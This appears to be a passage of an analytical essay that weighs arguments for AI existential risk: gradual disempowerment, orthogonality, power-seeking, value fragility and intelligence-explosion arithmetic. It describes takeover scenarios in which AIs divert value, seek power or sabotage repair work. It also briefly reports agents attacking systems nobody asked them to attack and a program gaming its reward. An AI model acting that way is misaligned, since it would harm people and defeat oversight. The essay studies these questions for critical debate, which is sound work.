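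Defenders sometimes illustrate that pressure with two rival teams. One tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week, and the other adds the condition that its human members must stay in charge. The team without the condition wins, and its humans are no longer in charge. This assumes that the weaker team doesn't survive, and that keeping people in charge puts a team at enough of a disadvantage to lose. Davidson's point about ownership is a strong reply. An owner could let an AI run the business unsupervised and still collect the profits, so competition gives the owner no reason to give up ownership.

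That works only if the AI passes the profits on. When Davidson tried to build the most convincing version of the scenario, he gave it AIs that don't. In this version, about twenty leading companies compete, people prefer flattering AIs to truthful ones, and the AIs give users a little of what they want while diverting more than 99% of the value to their own ends. Davidson found this coherent and more persuasive than he had expected. He also tried a version in which AIs could be faithful, but companies stopped selling truthful ones because the truth embarrassed them. He guessed that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite faithful AI are a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

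Kulveit says the argument does not require misaligned AI in the ordinary sense, meaning AI that fails to do what its developers want and approve of. AIs could serve a company or ministry just as intended and still leave the people inside it with nothing to decide. But this does not answer Davidson's question of why those people wouldn't notice and change the AIs' instructions.

### Whether the loss would last

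*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines disempowerment as permanent only when people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. People can delegate a great deal to AI without reaching that point, as long as they keep the right to decide, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. For example, a company that lets software set its prices can usually reverse that decision quickly.

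A gradual process also gives people time to react. Davidson thinks this is a reason to leave much of the problem until it starts to appear, when people would understand it better and have powerful AI to help. He also doubts that AIs would stay slightly unfaithful for long, because the scenario takes years and people could use that time to set millions of AIs to work on fixing the fault. If those AIs were faithful enough to make progress, each improvement would help with the next. Otherwise they would be sabotaging the work, which is the kind of scheming that Kulveit and colleagues wanted to avoid assuming.

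Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", whereas people have always organised against new technologies, reinterpreted them or put them to other uses. Davidson similarly asked why the economy, culture and the state, if they reinforce one another and all serve people tolerably well now, wouldn't help one another continue to do so.

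Defenders can point out that AI keeps getting cheaper and better at human work, which pushes in one direction. Some also include opposition, as Duvenaud does with his full-time activists. But opposition only helps if it has leverage, and on the paper's account, the threat to stop working weakens as AI takes over the work. A protest movement that forms while employers still need people therefore has a much better chance than one that forms twenty years later. Jedlička thinks people may react early, and that the expectation of advanced AI could disrupt society before the AI itself arrives. If so, the slide might stop, or it might turn into open conflict with an uncertain result. An argument that the loss would be permanent has to address when resistance would form, and the modest premise that AI will improve gradually makes early resistance easier.

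### What replaced the old assumptions

| Argument | What it gives up | What it needs instead | Does the old assumption imply the new one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | AI far more able than people | A vast number of human-level AIs that act together, with too few AIs on people's side to stop them | Only the part about ability |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Sudden jumps in ability, and AIs that scheme for power | Institutions that serve people mainly because they need them, other protections too weak to hold alone, and no recovery in time | No |

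Karnofsky's premise clearly assumes less about ability than a premise of superintelligence does, because anything far smarter than people can also do what people do. But it does not assume less about coordination, since someone can believe that a single superintelligence would defeat humanity and still doubt that 300 million separate systems would ever agree to try.

Kulveit and colleagues' premises are about different things from the ones they replaced, so neither set is logically weaker than the other. The new premises can still be more probable, and many people will find them so. That may be partly because readers have had very little time to think up objections to a state that stops needing its taxpayers, whereas films and books have had them thinking about scheming machines for decades. Both arguments add ways for things to go wrong, so a low credence in superintelligence is no longer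 enough to justify a low credence in extreme outcomes.

Leaving out superintelligence also weakens some of the critics' replies. Davidson relies on superhuman advisers to warn the powerful and on millions of fast-thinking AI researchers to repair unfaithful systems. If AI never gets far beyond human ability, the advisers will make roughly the same mistakes as human advisers, many of whom leaders already ignore. If AI does get that far, his replies are stronger, but so is the older worry about what a superintelligence might do by itself.

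## When a key word changes meaning between steps

An argument can also seem to assume very little because one of its words has two meanings. Suppose a club lets anyone who can drive take the minibus, and Priya, who is fourteen, can drive because she learned on her parents' farm. Both premises are true, but it doesn't follow that she may take the minibus, because "can drive" means having a licence in the rule and knowing how in Priya's case. Philosophers call this equivocation. It makes an argument invalid, so even complete confidence in the premises sets no minimum probability for the conclusion.

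In arguments about AI, the two meanings are usually weak and strong versions of the same idea, which makes the change harder to notice. The argument then draws its conclusion from the strong version when the listener has agreed only to the weak one.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find this mistake in what they take to be the standard argument for existential risk from AI:

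1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk for humanity.

The second premise is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals vary independently. Bostrom chose the name because he pictures the two as axes of a graph. On this view, a machine of almost any ability could have the goal of curing diseases, counting grains of sand or making as many paperclips as possible.

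Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The superintelligence in the first premise outperforms people at nearly everything, so it has *general* intelligence. The second premise is about *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A chess program that gets better at chess doesn't start trying to lose, so improving this kind of skill doesn't change a system's goals.

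They then argue that if both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals, and someone raised to count grains of sand might decide that this was a waste of a life. A mind that outdid people at nearly everything should be able to question its goals too.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but is not dangerous, because it can't process anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, such a system would have to take account of things outside the game, such as its power supply, its opponent's weaknesses and its off switch. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine that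 could do the general's job could also ask whether winning at Go matters. They object that proponents allow the machine to think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not "Some things are more important than me winning at Go", a distinction that looks arbitrary.

### The argument without the word

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. If he is right, the argument can do without the word "intelligence" altogether:

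1. People may build an AI that is far better than they are at achieving goals in the world, and they would not be able to control it.
2. An AI with this ability could have almost any goal, including one that it would best achieve by killing everyone.
3. Such an AI therefore poses an existential risk.

Häggström also explains why the line between the machine's thoughts isn't arbitrary. A superintelligent Go player could consider every claim on Müller and Cannon's list without concluding that every one is true. Greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the machine will correctly conclude that sparing humanity is no better than killing everyone, other things being equal. If "better" means "causes less suffering", it may agree that sparing people is better and still not care.

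Reflection wouldn't normally change its goal either, because an agent would judge any new goal by its present one. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would switch to protecting ecosystems only if the switch led to more paperclips, which it usually wouldn't. Häggström allows for odd exceptions. For example, a stronger AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip unless the machine changed its goal, and offer a huge number of them if it did.

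Müller and Cannon also presented their paper to readers of the forum LessWrong, in the post *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?* One reader asked why a system with purely instrumental intelligence couldn't improve itself and seize the world's resources. Müller and Cannon answered that such intelligence would be "very limited". They thought existential risk would require a fairly high degree of generality, which "would then exclude orthogonality".

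The first part of their answer is reasonable, since a machine that knows only Go can't take over anything. The second part doesn't follow, because a more general system can take more facts into account but may use them all to pursue the goal it already has. As another reader put it, agents can consider any proposition without being moved by it. A good con artist, for example, understands how much a victim will suffer and uses that understanding to time the next request for money.

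Müller and Cannon can exclude orthogonality only if moral understanding brings moral motivation with it. Häggström concedes that his argument fails if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any such agent who knows them will act on them. All three are disputed philosophical claims, and he is sceptical of the combination but doesn't rule it out. Müller and Cannon say that one can assume moral insight without motivation, but that the assumption needs defending. The two sides therefore disagree about motivation, but the argument doesn't depend on a double meaning of "intelligence".

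The argument's conclusion is weak because the orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an AI *can* have. Häggström notes that "poses an existential risk" requires only a probability above zero. He puts the risk from AI over the next hundred years at around 10%, but for reasons he gives in a book, not because of this argument. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, objects that advocates often defend the claim that a hostile AI is theoretically possible and then write as if they had shown a substantial chance of one. The possibility is a good answer to someone who thinks an intelligent machine must be kind, but it is not a reason to expect a hostile one.

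### From useful to catastrophic

Proponents usually rely on instrumental convergence to get from possible to likely. If power is useful for almost any goal, an AI might seek it whatever its goal happens to be. But Thorstad points out that Bostrom's well-known statement of the thesis combines two claims, joined by the word "implying", and that the argument for catastrophe needs a third:

1. Some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
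2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control.

The first claim is about goals, and the second is about agents, which usually have several goals at once. Thorstad, for example, has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, because he has other goals too.

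The same example shows how much the second claim differs from the third. Thorstad pursues money, in the sense of hoping to receive a salary every month. Far fewer people pursue it at serious expense to others, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks most people would find world domination unappealing even if they could have it. "Pursues money" describes both a teacher and a bank robber, and "seeks power" covers at least as wide a range, from an AI that asks for a faster computer to one that disables an army.

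The word "power" has a similar problem. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney roughly defines it as the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. He imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to go along with anything the others suggest. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney expects power to become at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way. People who worry about AI probably have that situation in mind, but it is a further assumption that doesn't follow from power being useful.

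### From slightly to catastrophically misaligned

Many proponents try to establish the third claim by first arguing that AI systems will be misaligned. Thorstad finds the same shift from a weak meaning to a strong one here. The AI that slightly overvalues green tea counts as misaligned, but the argument works only if developers build something much worse. Thorstad suggests two definitions that would be strong enough. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an AI treats people losing control as far less harmful than it is. In *rapid swamping*, an AI values something else so much that an achievable amount of that thing outweighs the harm of people losing control.

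Swamping is closer to ordinary misalignment than it sounds. Suppose an AI values humanity's control over its own future at a trillion points and each extra cup of green tea someone drinks at one point. Human control matters enormously to it compared with a single cup. But if it could take over the world and make eight billion people each drink three extra cups a day, it would gain a trillion points in about six weeks, so a slight error in how it values each cup could add up to a catastrophe.

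Whether training is likely to produce errors of this kind is a separate question. Thorstad reviews the usual examples of training gone wrong. One program, rewarded when it could see no dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to collect keys and open chests with them, but ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. These systems were misaligned, but they were very simple, and their behavior was far from an attempt to disempower humanity.

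Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, about a scenario from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. GPT-4o said it would not do this and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that such a model wouldn't misunderstand the instruction as a crude program might. It is weaker evidence about what a model would do, because Häggström's Go player could also explain what is wrong with killing people. Behaviour is a better guide, and the attack by OpenAI's agents on systems that nobody had asked them to attack shows that misbehaviour by modern AI can go beyond putting a bucket on its head. That attack still falls far short of either of Thorstad's strong definitions.

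Some proponents try to prove that small errors are enough. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI that controls two switches at a railway junction:

| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
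| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three settings out of four, but if it is powerful enough to get what it values most, it will crash the trains. The researchers prove that this problem generalizes to any world with finitely many states, none of which people regard as perfect. If a safety test lets an AI disagree with people about even one state, some set of values will pass the test and lead an AI with unlimited power to bring about the worst state. In a world with a million states, those values could match people's own on 999,999 of them.

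But "small" here refers to how many states the AI gets wrong, and it is almost as wrong as it could be about the crash. The theorem proves that such values exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives a reason to doubt that it is. People who think human values are fragile often argue that leaving out one value, such as the dislike of boredom, could ruin the future. Grace answers that a face without a nose doesn't look like a face either, yet systems that learn from photographs rarely leave out noses. A person listing human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose, but a system that learns from a lot of data tends to be slightly wrong in many places instead.

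Slight errors of that sort can still be harmful, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) show in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their example, an agent must pass through an unpleasant intermediate stage to reach a valuable goal, then wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal is worth 100, the intermediate stage is worth -1, and each wait lasts about 100 steps. An agent that keeps pursuing the goal averages roughly 1 per step. Suppose the designer then mistakenly gives the intermediate stage a small reward of 5 because it leads to something good. The agent can collect 5 on every step by staying there forever, while the designer loses 1 on every step.

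This is the worst possible result in their example, and they call it severe misalignment. It depends on the goal being hard to revisit and the intermediate stage being easy to stay in. It is severe only compared with the other possible results in a very small imaginary world, so it doesn't support any conclusion about human extinction.

The same three researchers have since proposed a way to measure the difference, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026). They compare the results of an AI's actions with two reference points. The first is how good things would be if nobody deployed the AI, and the second is how good they would be in a world whose condition had nothing to do with human preferences. An AI causes harm if it leaves things worse than the first reference point, and the harm is more catastrophic the closer things get to the second. A robot that knocks over a vase has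 done harm, but it has brought the world barely any closer to one in which everything people have built is gone.

### Catastrophe without malice

Proponents have a good reply to Thorstad, which is that a sufficiently capable AI with unlimited aims wouldn't need to be unusually hostile to people. The AI that values green tea illustrates this. However many points it gives to human control, enough tea will be worth more, as long as each cup adds the same number of points. Multiplying the points for human control by ten would only raise the amount of tea needed from six weeks' worth to a little over a year's.

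*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a mathematical version of this case. The AI it considers has a fixed objective that scores only outcomes and imperfectly captures what its designer wants. The AI knows how the world works and chooses the course of action that scores highest. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable AI of this kind tends to cause a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about human preferences. An incompetent AI is safer because it can't pursue an objective effectively. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, whereas a superintelligent robot with an arbitrary objective might rearrange the world to suit that objective.

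Their result covers objectives learned from human feedback as well as handwritten ones. That partly answers Thorstad, who thinks badly specified goals are mainly a danger when programmers have to write them as simple formulas.

Tarsney adds a reason why such an AI would want a great deal of power. He assumes an agent that always chooses the option with the best expected result by its own standards. With absolute power, the agent could bring about its favourite outcome with certainty, so no other position would be better for it, and nearly absolute power would be almost as attractive.

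The reply depends on several assumptions that are easy to miss:

- **The AI's aims have no low ceiling.** If all the tea in the world could never be worth more than half a trillion points to the AI, it would never trade away human control for tea.
- **It judges only outcomes.** Marklund and colleagues exclude objectives that judge the AI's actions directly, as when developers train a system to imitate what people do.
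- **It really does maximise its objective.** Their model assumes this. Developers might reward a system for high scores during training without producing a system that will do anything for a higher score.
- **Great power is within reach at an acceptable price.** Tarsney says the temptation is weaker if an agent can already expect a very good result without seeking power, or if seeking it is very costly. In a world of many strong competitors, he thinks instrumental convergence might tell us little about what an AI would do.

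With these assumptions, the reply is strong and doesn't depend on malice. But the assumptions describe a particular kind of AI, and someone can agree that future systems will have goals without accepting that they will be of this kind.

### What "goal-directed" means

Grace argued in 2022 that the usual case for existential risk may use "goal-directed" in two different senses. The case says that companies will want goal-directed AI because it is useful, and that goal-directed AI will try to control everything. An AI that maximises a utility function, meaning a complete scoring of possible outcomes, has a reason to control anything that could affect its score. A weaker kind of goal-directed system brings about a certain result fairly reliably but doesn't take every opportunity to do so.

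A thermostat is only weakly goal-directed. A slightly stronger system might also open and close the windows. At the far end of the range, Grace imagines a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, buying research, influencing the local culture and building a mining empire. Customers would pay for a system that manages the windows, but would probably be unhappy with one that builds mines. Grace therefore expects the market to favour moderate goal-directedness, and notes that employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to those who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways.

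A house-tidying robot could even run on a huge number of reflexes, each controlling how it moves in a particular situation. It would reliably tidy the house but have no tendency to look for strange new ways to do it.

Proponents can answer that a system with inconsistent preferences wastes effort, so it has a reason to become more consistent and more like a maximiser. Grace agrees there may be some pressure in this direction but doubts that it always works. Suppose an AI prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It might try to fix this by coming to like oranges only as much as pears. But it now prefers apples to bananas, bananas to pears, and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular.

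Events have weakened part of Grace's case. In one of her scenarios, most customers want systems that simply turn an input into an output, like the chatbots and image generators of 2022. Companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, and the attack by OpenAI's agents shows that such systems can find methods nobody wanted. Her distinction still matters, because a system can carry out a long task without valuing that task above everything else.

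### Testing an argument by substitution

A reader can check for changes of meaning by writing down one definition of each important term and putting it in place of the term wherever it appears. If a premise stops being obvious, the argument was relying on a second meaning. Take this short argument:

1. Companies will build goal-directed AI.
2. Some of it will be misaligned.
3. Goal-directed, misaligned AI will seek power.
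4. If a very capable AI seeks power, humanity may well lose control.

All four premises sound plausible. The table gives each term a weak and a strong definition.

| Term | Weak definition | Strong definition |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed | Tends to bring about a certain result | Takes every effective opportunity to bring about a certain result |
| Misaligned | Has goals that differ at all from the intended ones | Would sacrifice human control for its own goals |
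| Seeks power | Acquires something useful for its goals | Tries to take control from people |

With the weak definitions, the first three premises are easy to accept, but the fourth becomes the claim that humanity may lose control because a capable AI has acquired something useful, such as more storage space. With the strong definitions, the third and fourth premises are much more convincing, but the first two become bold predictions about what companies will build and what training will produce, and they need their own evidence.

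The test also applies to critics' arguments. When Müller and Cannon say that a general intelligence could "reflect on goals", they might mean that it could think about whether its goals are good, or that it could come to reject them. The first claim is easy to accept, but only the second would lead a paperclip maximiser to abandon its goal.

A premise that stops being obvious may still be true. Some definitions between the two extremes may also make every premise fairly likely. Grace says that people are probably not very far along the range from thermostat to perfect maximiser, but are already enough like maximisers to be alarming. An AI no more single-minded than an ambitious politician would not meet the strong definition of "goal-directed", but it could still be dangerous if its abilities were far greater than the politician's.

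## Small improvements that accumulate

An argument can reach an extreme conclusion from a modest premise by repeating a step, even if every word keeps the same meaning throughout. Savings that earn 7% a year grow only a little in the first year, but after fifty years they are about 29 times the original sum. Accepting "7% a year" here means accepting fifty claims, one for each year, and assuming that nobody withdraws the money.

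Harris assumed that any progress at all, if repeated, would eventually lead to superintelligence. Some kinds of progress wouldn't. If one generation of machines improves on the last by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on, progress never stops, but the machines never become more than about 21% better than they were at the start. If every generation brings a 10% improvement instead, the machines are a hundred times better after 49 generations. Both series begin with a 10% gain, so the first improvement doesn't show which one is under way.

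### Machines that design machines

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in a 1965 article, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, which would make the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

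The first round of improvement seems to follow from the definition, because a machine that is better at design than the people who built it should be able to build something better than itself. But Good compares the machine with one person, and no one person builds a leading AI system. A machine could outdo any individual and still be worse at building AI than the company of several thousand people that made it. Running many copies might close that gap, going by Karnofsky's arithmetic. The later rounds also need an unstated premise, that more intelligence keeps bringing enough extra design ability at levels nobody has observed.

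The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set the argument out in stages. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His premises are:

1. People will build AI before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
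3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

He concludes that AI++ will arrive before too long, and he attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to the conclusion and to every premise.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Many people who expected an intelligence explosion predicted it within a few decades, and he thought allowing centuries made the prediction conservative. His conclusion, like Harris's, therefore does not support a near date.

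The premise that AI leads to AI+ depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software might not be extendible either, because making an accurate copy more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. He expects a learning algorithm to be extendible, and the machine learning behind today's language models has been so far. His definition makes the rest of this step trivial, much as Dung's definition of "capable" does, so the only doubt is whether the method that reaches human level will be extendible.

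### What the defeaters clause leaves out

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk. In an article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, he complained that "absent defeaters" covers anything that may get in the way. If he were right, the conclusion would be only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it.

In the more careful written version, Chalmers defines a defeater as something that stops intelligent systems from using an ability they have to create other intelligent systems. His examples are disasters, disinclination and deliberate prevention. If the ability runs out because each improvement makes the next one too hard, that makes a premise false and doesn't count as a defeater. The argument therefore has content, but its conclusion holds only if nothing interferes, and removing that condition requires a further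 premise that nothing will interfere.

Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, with people or machines choosing not to go on. Some developers are now discussing limits. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued for a common measure of progress that could inform shared safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Jared Kaplan (2026) of Anthropic, describes the proposal as a commitment by companies not to pass a given level until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Such a limit would be a defeater for as long as companies kept to it, but it is designed only to delay the next step.

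### The premise that repeats

Chalmers uses mathematical induction to get from AI+ to AI++. Each machine in a series creates a significantly more intelligent one, so the series eventually reaches superintelligence. This assumes what he calls a proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural objection to this thesis. He replies that fairly small differences between people seem to make a large difference to what they design, giving the example of Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer, while the average person has designed nothing of comparable importance.

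Turing is one data point from within the human range, and the thesis has to hold well outside it. But Chalmers notes that it only has to hold for a limited number of generations, which could all belong to one particular type of system. If superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence and each generation gains 10%, 49 generations are enough. Someone who is 99% sure that each generation will succeed should be at least 51% sure that all of them will, or 61% sure if the doubts are independent. The real figure may well be higher, because whatever makes one generation succeed would probably help the others too.

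The generations could also get shorter. Chalmers quotes an early version of this idea from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later co-founded MIRI. Suppose computer speed doubles with every two years of design work, and human-level AIs take over the work. Once their own speed has doubled, they get through the next two years' work in one year, then in six months, then in three:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first generation of AI takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the total never passes four years, because each generation uses up exactly half of the time that remains. If each generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last, speed and intelligence both grow beyond any limit within those four years. Chalmers accepts that physics would stop this growth at some point, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the limits.

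Manufacturing would limit this schedule long before physics did. The twentieth generation lasts two minutes, in which the AIs must design a new processor, get it manufactured and install it. Thinking faster doesn't make a chip factory run faster. If manufacturing takes at least a month, the generations stop shrinking at a month, and speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time. But it could still double every month, and forty more doublings would multiply it by about a trillion. So the extreme outcome depends on how many doublings are left before something else runs out, not on reaching infinite speed.

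### Diminishing returns

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion haven't supported their assumptions about growth. He gives several reasons for doubt, including diminishing returns. Researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. He finds the leading arguments for an intelligence explosion too weak to overcome these doubts.

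Thorstad also disputes Bostrom's suggestion that "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could fall rapidly as the system improves. According to a forum *Summary* of Thorstad's paper, Bostrom supports this with the historical pace of hardware and software, which he takes to mean that machine intelligence has been doubling every 18 months. Thorstad answers that fifty years of better hardware have brought smaller and smaller gains in intelligence. Doubling the number of transistors does not double a machine's intelligence, but a premise about transistors can easily be mistaken for one about intelligence.

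Research can have diminishing returns and still produce very large gains. In the best-known measurement of ideas getting harder to find, the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. That is just over four doublings of the research workforce. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times in the same period, or roughly five times for each doubling of researchers.

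The best reply to Thorstad is that the outcome depends on how fast returns diminish compared with how fast the research workforce can grow. Human researchers take decades to raise and train, while AI researchers can be copied, and each improvement may make all of them more productive. Economic models that include diminishing returns can therefore still predict accelerating growth once AI does most of the work. *Rebooting the singularity*, a draft paper that is half philosophy and half empirical work, defends the singularity hypothesis against critics of this kind. The reply replaces a general doubt about diminishing returns with a rate that someone could measure, but it doesn't show that returns to AI research are high enough. The figures for chips can't settle that question, because they measure progress in transistors rather than in intelligence.

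### The threshold

Researchers use *r* for the number of times the quality of AI software doubles when the total research effort put in so far doubles. If *r* is 2, doubling the effort makes the software four times as good. If *r* is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple to make the software twice as good.

Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does research twice as fast. The rest is arithmetic:

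1. To double software quality, total effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last.
3. The AI doing the work is twice as fast as it was one doubling ago.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

When *r* is 1, the extra work and the extra speed cancel out, and doublings come at a steady rate. When *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and when it is below 1, each takes more. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

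| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to become about 1,000 times better (ten doublings) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 12 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 3 years |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 1 year 8 months |

The threshold separates accelerating growth from slowing growth, but slowing growth can still be drastic. At 1.2, software could mathematically double infinitely many times within about four and a half years. At 0.8, progress keeps slowing forever, but software still becomes a thousand times better in twelve years.

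The calculation also keeps *r* constant. If *r* starts at 1.2 but falls below 1 after a few doublings because good ideas become harder to find, the acceleration ends then. An estimate of *r* from past research is much weaker evidence about the tenth doubling than about the first few.

### Estimating the returns

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that researchers usually estimate *r* by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how much less computing a newer method needs for the same result) by the growth rate of research inputs. The estimates are very uncertain. An earlier model by Davidson and Tom Houlden, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), allowed values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. At 0.4, each doubling takes nearly three times as long as the last,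 and at 3.6 it takes about 40% less time.

Davidson also explains why the usual method may give too high an answer. Some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. In recent years companies have increased their computing power while inventing new algorithms, so part of the measured gain from the algorithms comes from the added computing power. In an explosion driven by software alone, computing power would stay roughly constant and that part of the gain would disappear.

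Davidson illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Matching that model with 2025 methods would have taken 10²⁶ operations, so the new methods look 3.3 times as efficient. At the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, they are only 2.5 times as efficient. Davidson concludes that the bias is probably small, because he guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, when computing power has had little time to grow. But with annual measurement and these numbers, the correction would cut *r* by about a quarter. An estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.91, which predicts a slowdown instead of an explosion.

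### Whether chips would hold it back

AI researchers also need to run experiments, which use up computing power. A bakery with one oven can hire fifty more bakers without baking much more bread. The derivation above assumed that better software speeds up the whole of research, and it changes a lot if experiments are a second ingredient in fixed supply. Suppose labour and computing matter equally, so that doubling the labour alone makes research about 1.4 times as fast. An AI that works twice as fast then speeds up research by only 1.4, and *r* has to exceed 2 before doublings get shorter. An *r* of 1.2 would no longer be nearly enough. (Better software may also make each experiment cheaper, which would bring the threshold back down.)

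Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses the same assumption to work backwards from an observed speed-up. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast as before. Better algorithms are only one source of capability, so Cotra reckons that algorithmic progress must have sped up two to three times. Labour is only one ingredient of algorithmic progress, so labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She puts the current figure at around ten times because the easy ideas are also used up faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve.

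On her figures, a tenfold gain in labour has produced only a twofold gain in progress. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks even this gain rules out the strongest version of the bottleneck argument. The growth of computing power hadn't accelerated, so if scarce computing power held research back tightly, faster labour would have made little difference. He still finds it plausible that computing power will become the bottleneck a bit later, and says an explosion is "far from inevitable".

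Kaplan reports that better algorithms have contributed more than bigger training runs to recent gains in capability, and that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This makes a software-driven explosion more plausible. But he also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find better algorithms.

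### A curve with a date built in

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with Scott Alexander among the authors. One of the forecasts behind it extrapolated METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before.

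Ten per cent sounds like a small adjustment to a trend. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. Starting from there, the adjustment has these effects:

| Time horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Doublings stay at 3.6 months | Each doubling 10% longer |
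|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 hours (about one working year) | 17 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 2 million hours (a thousand working years) | 29 months | 58 months | 132 months |
| Infinite | 36 months | Never | Never |

The three curves start close together, and several years of noisy data might fit any of them, but they later diverge widely. On the shrinking curve, the horizon becomes infinite after 36 months, because the series 3.6 + 3.24 + 2.92 + ... sums to 36.

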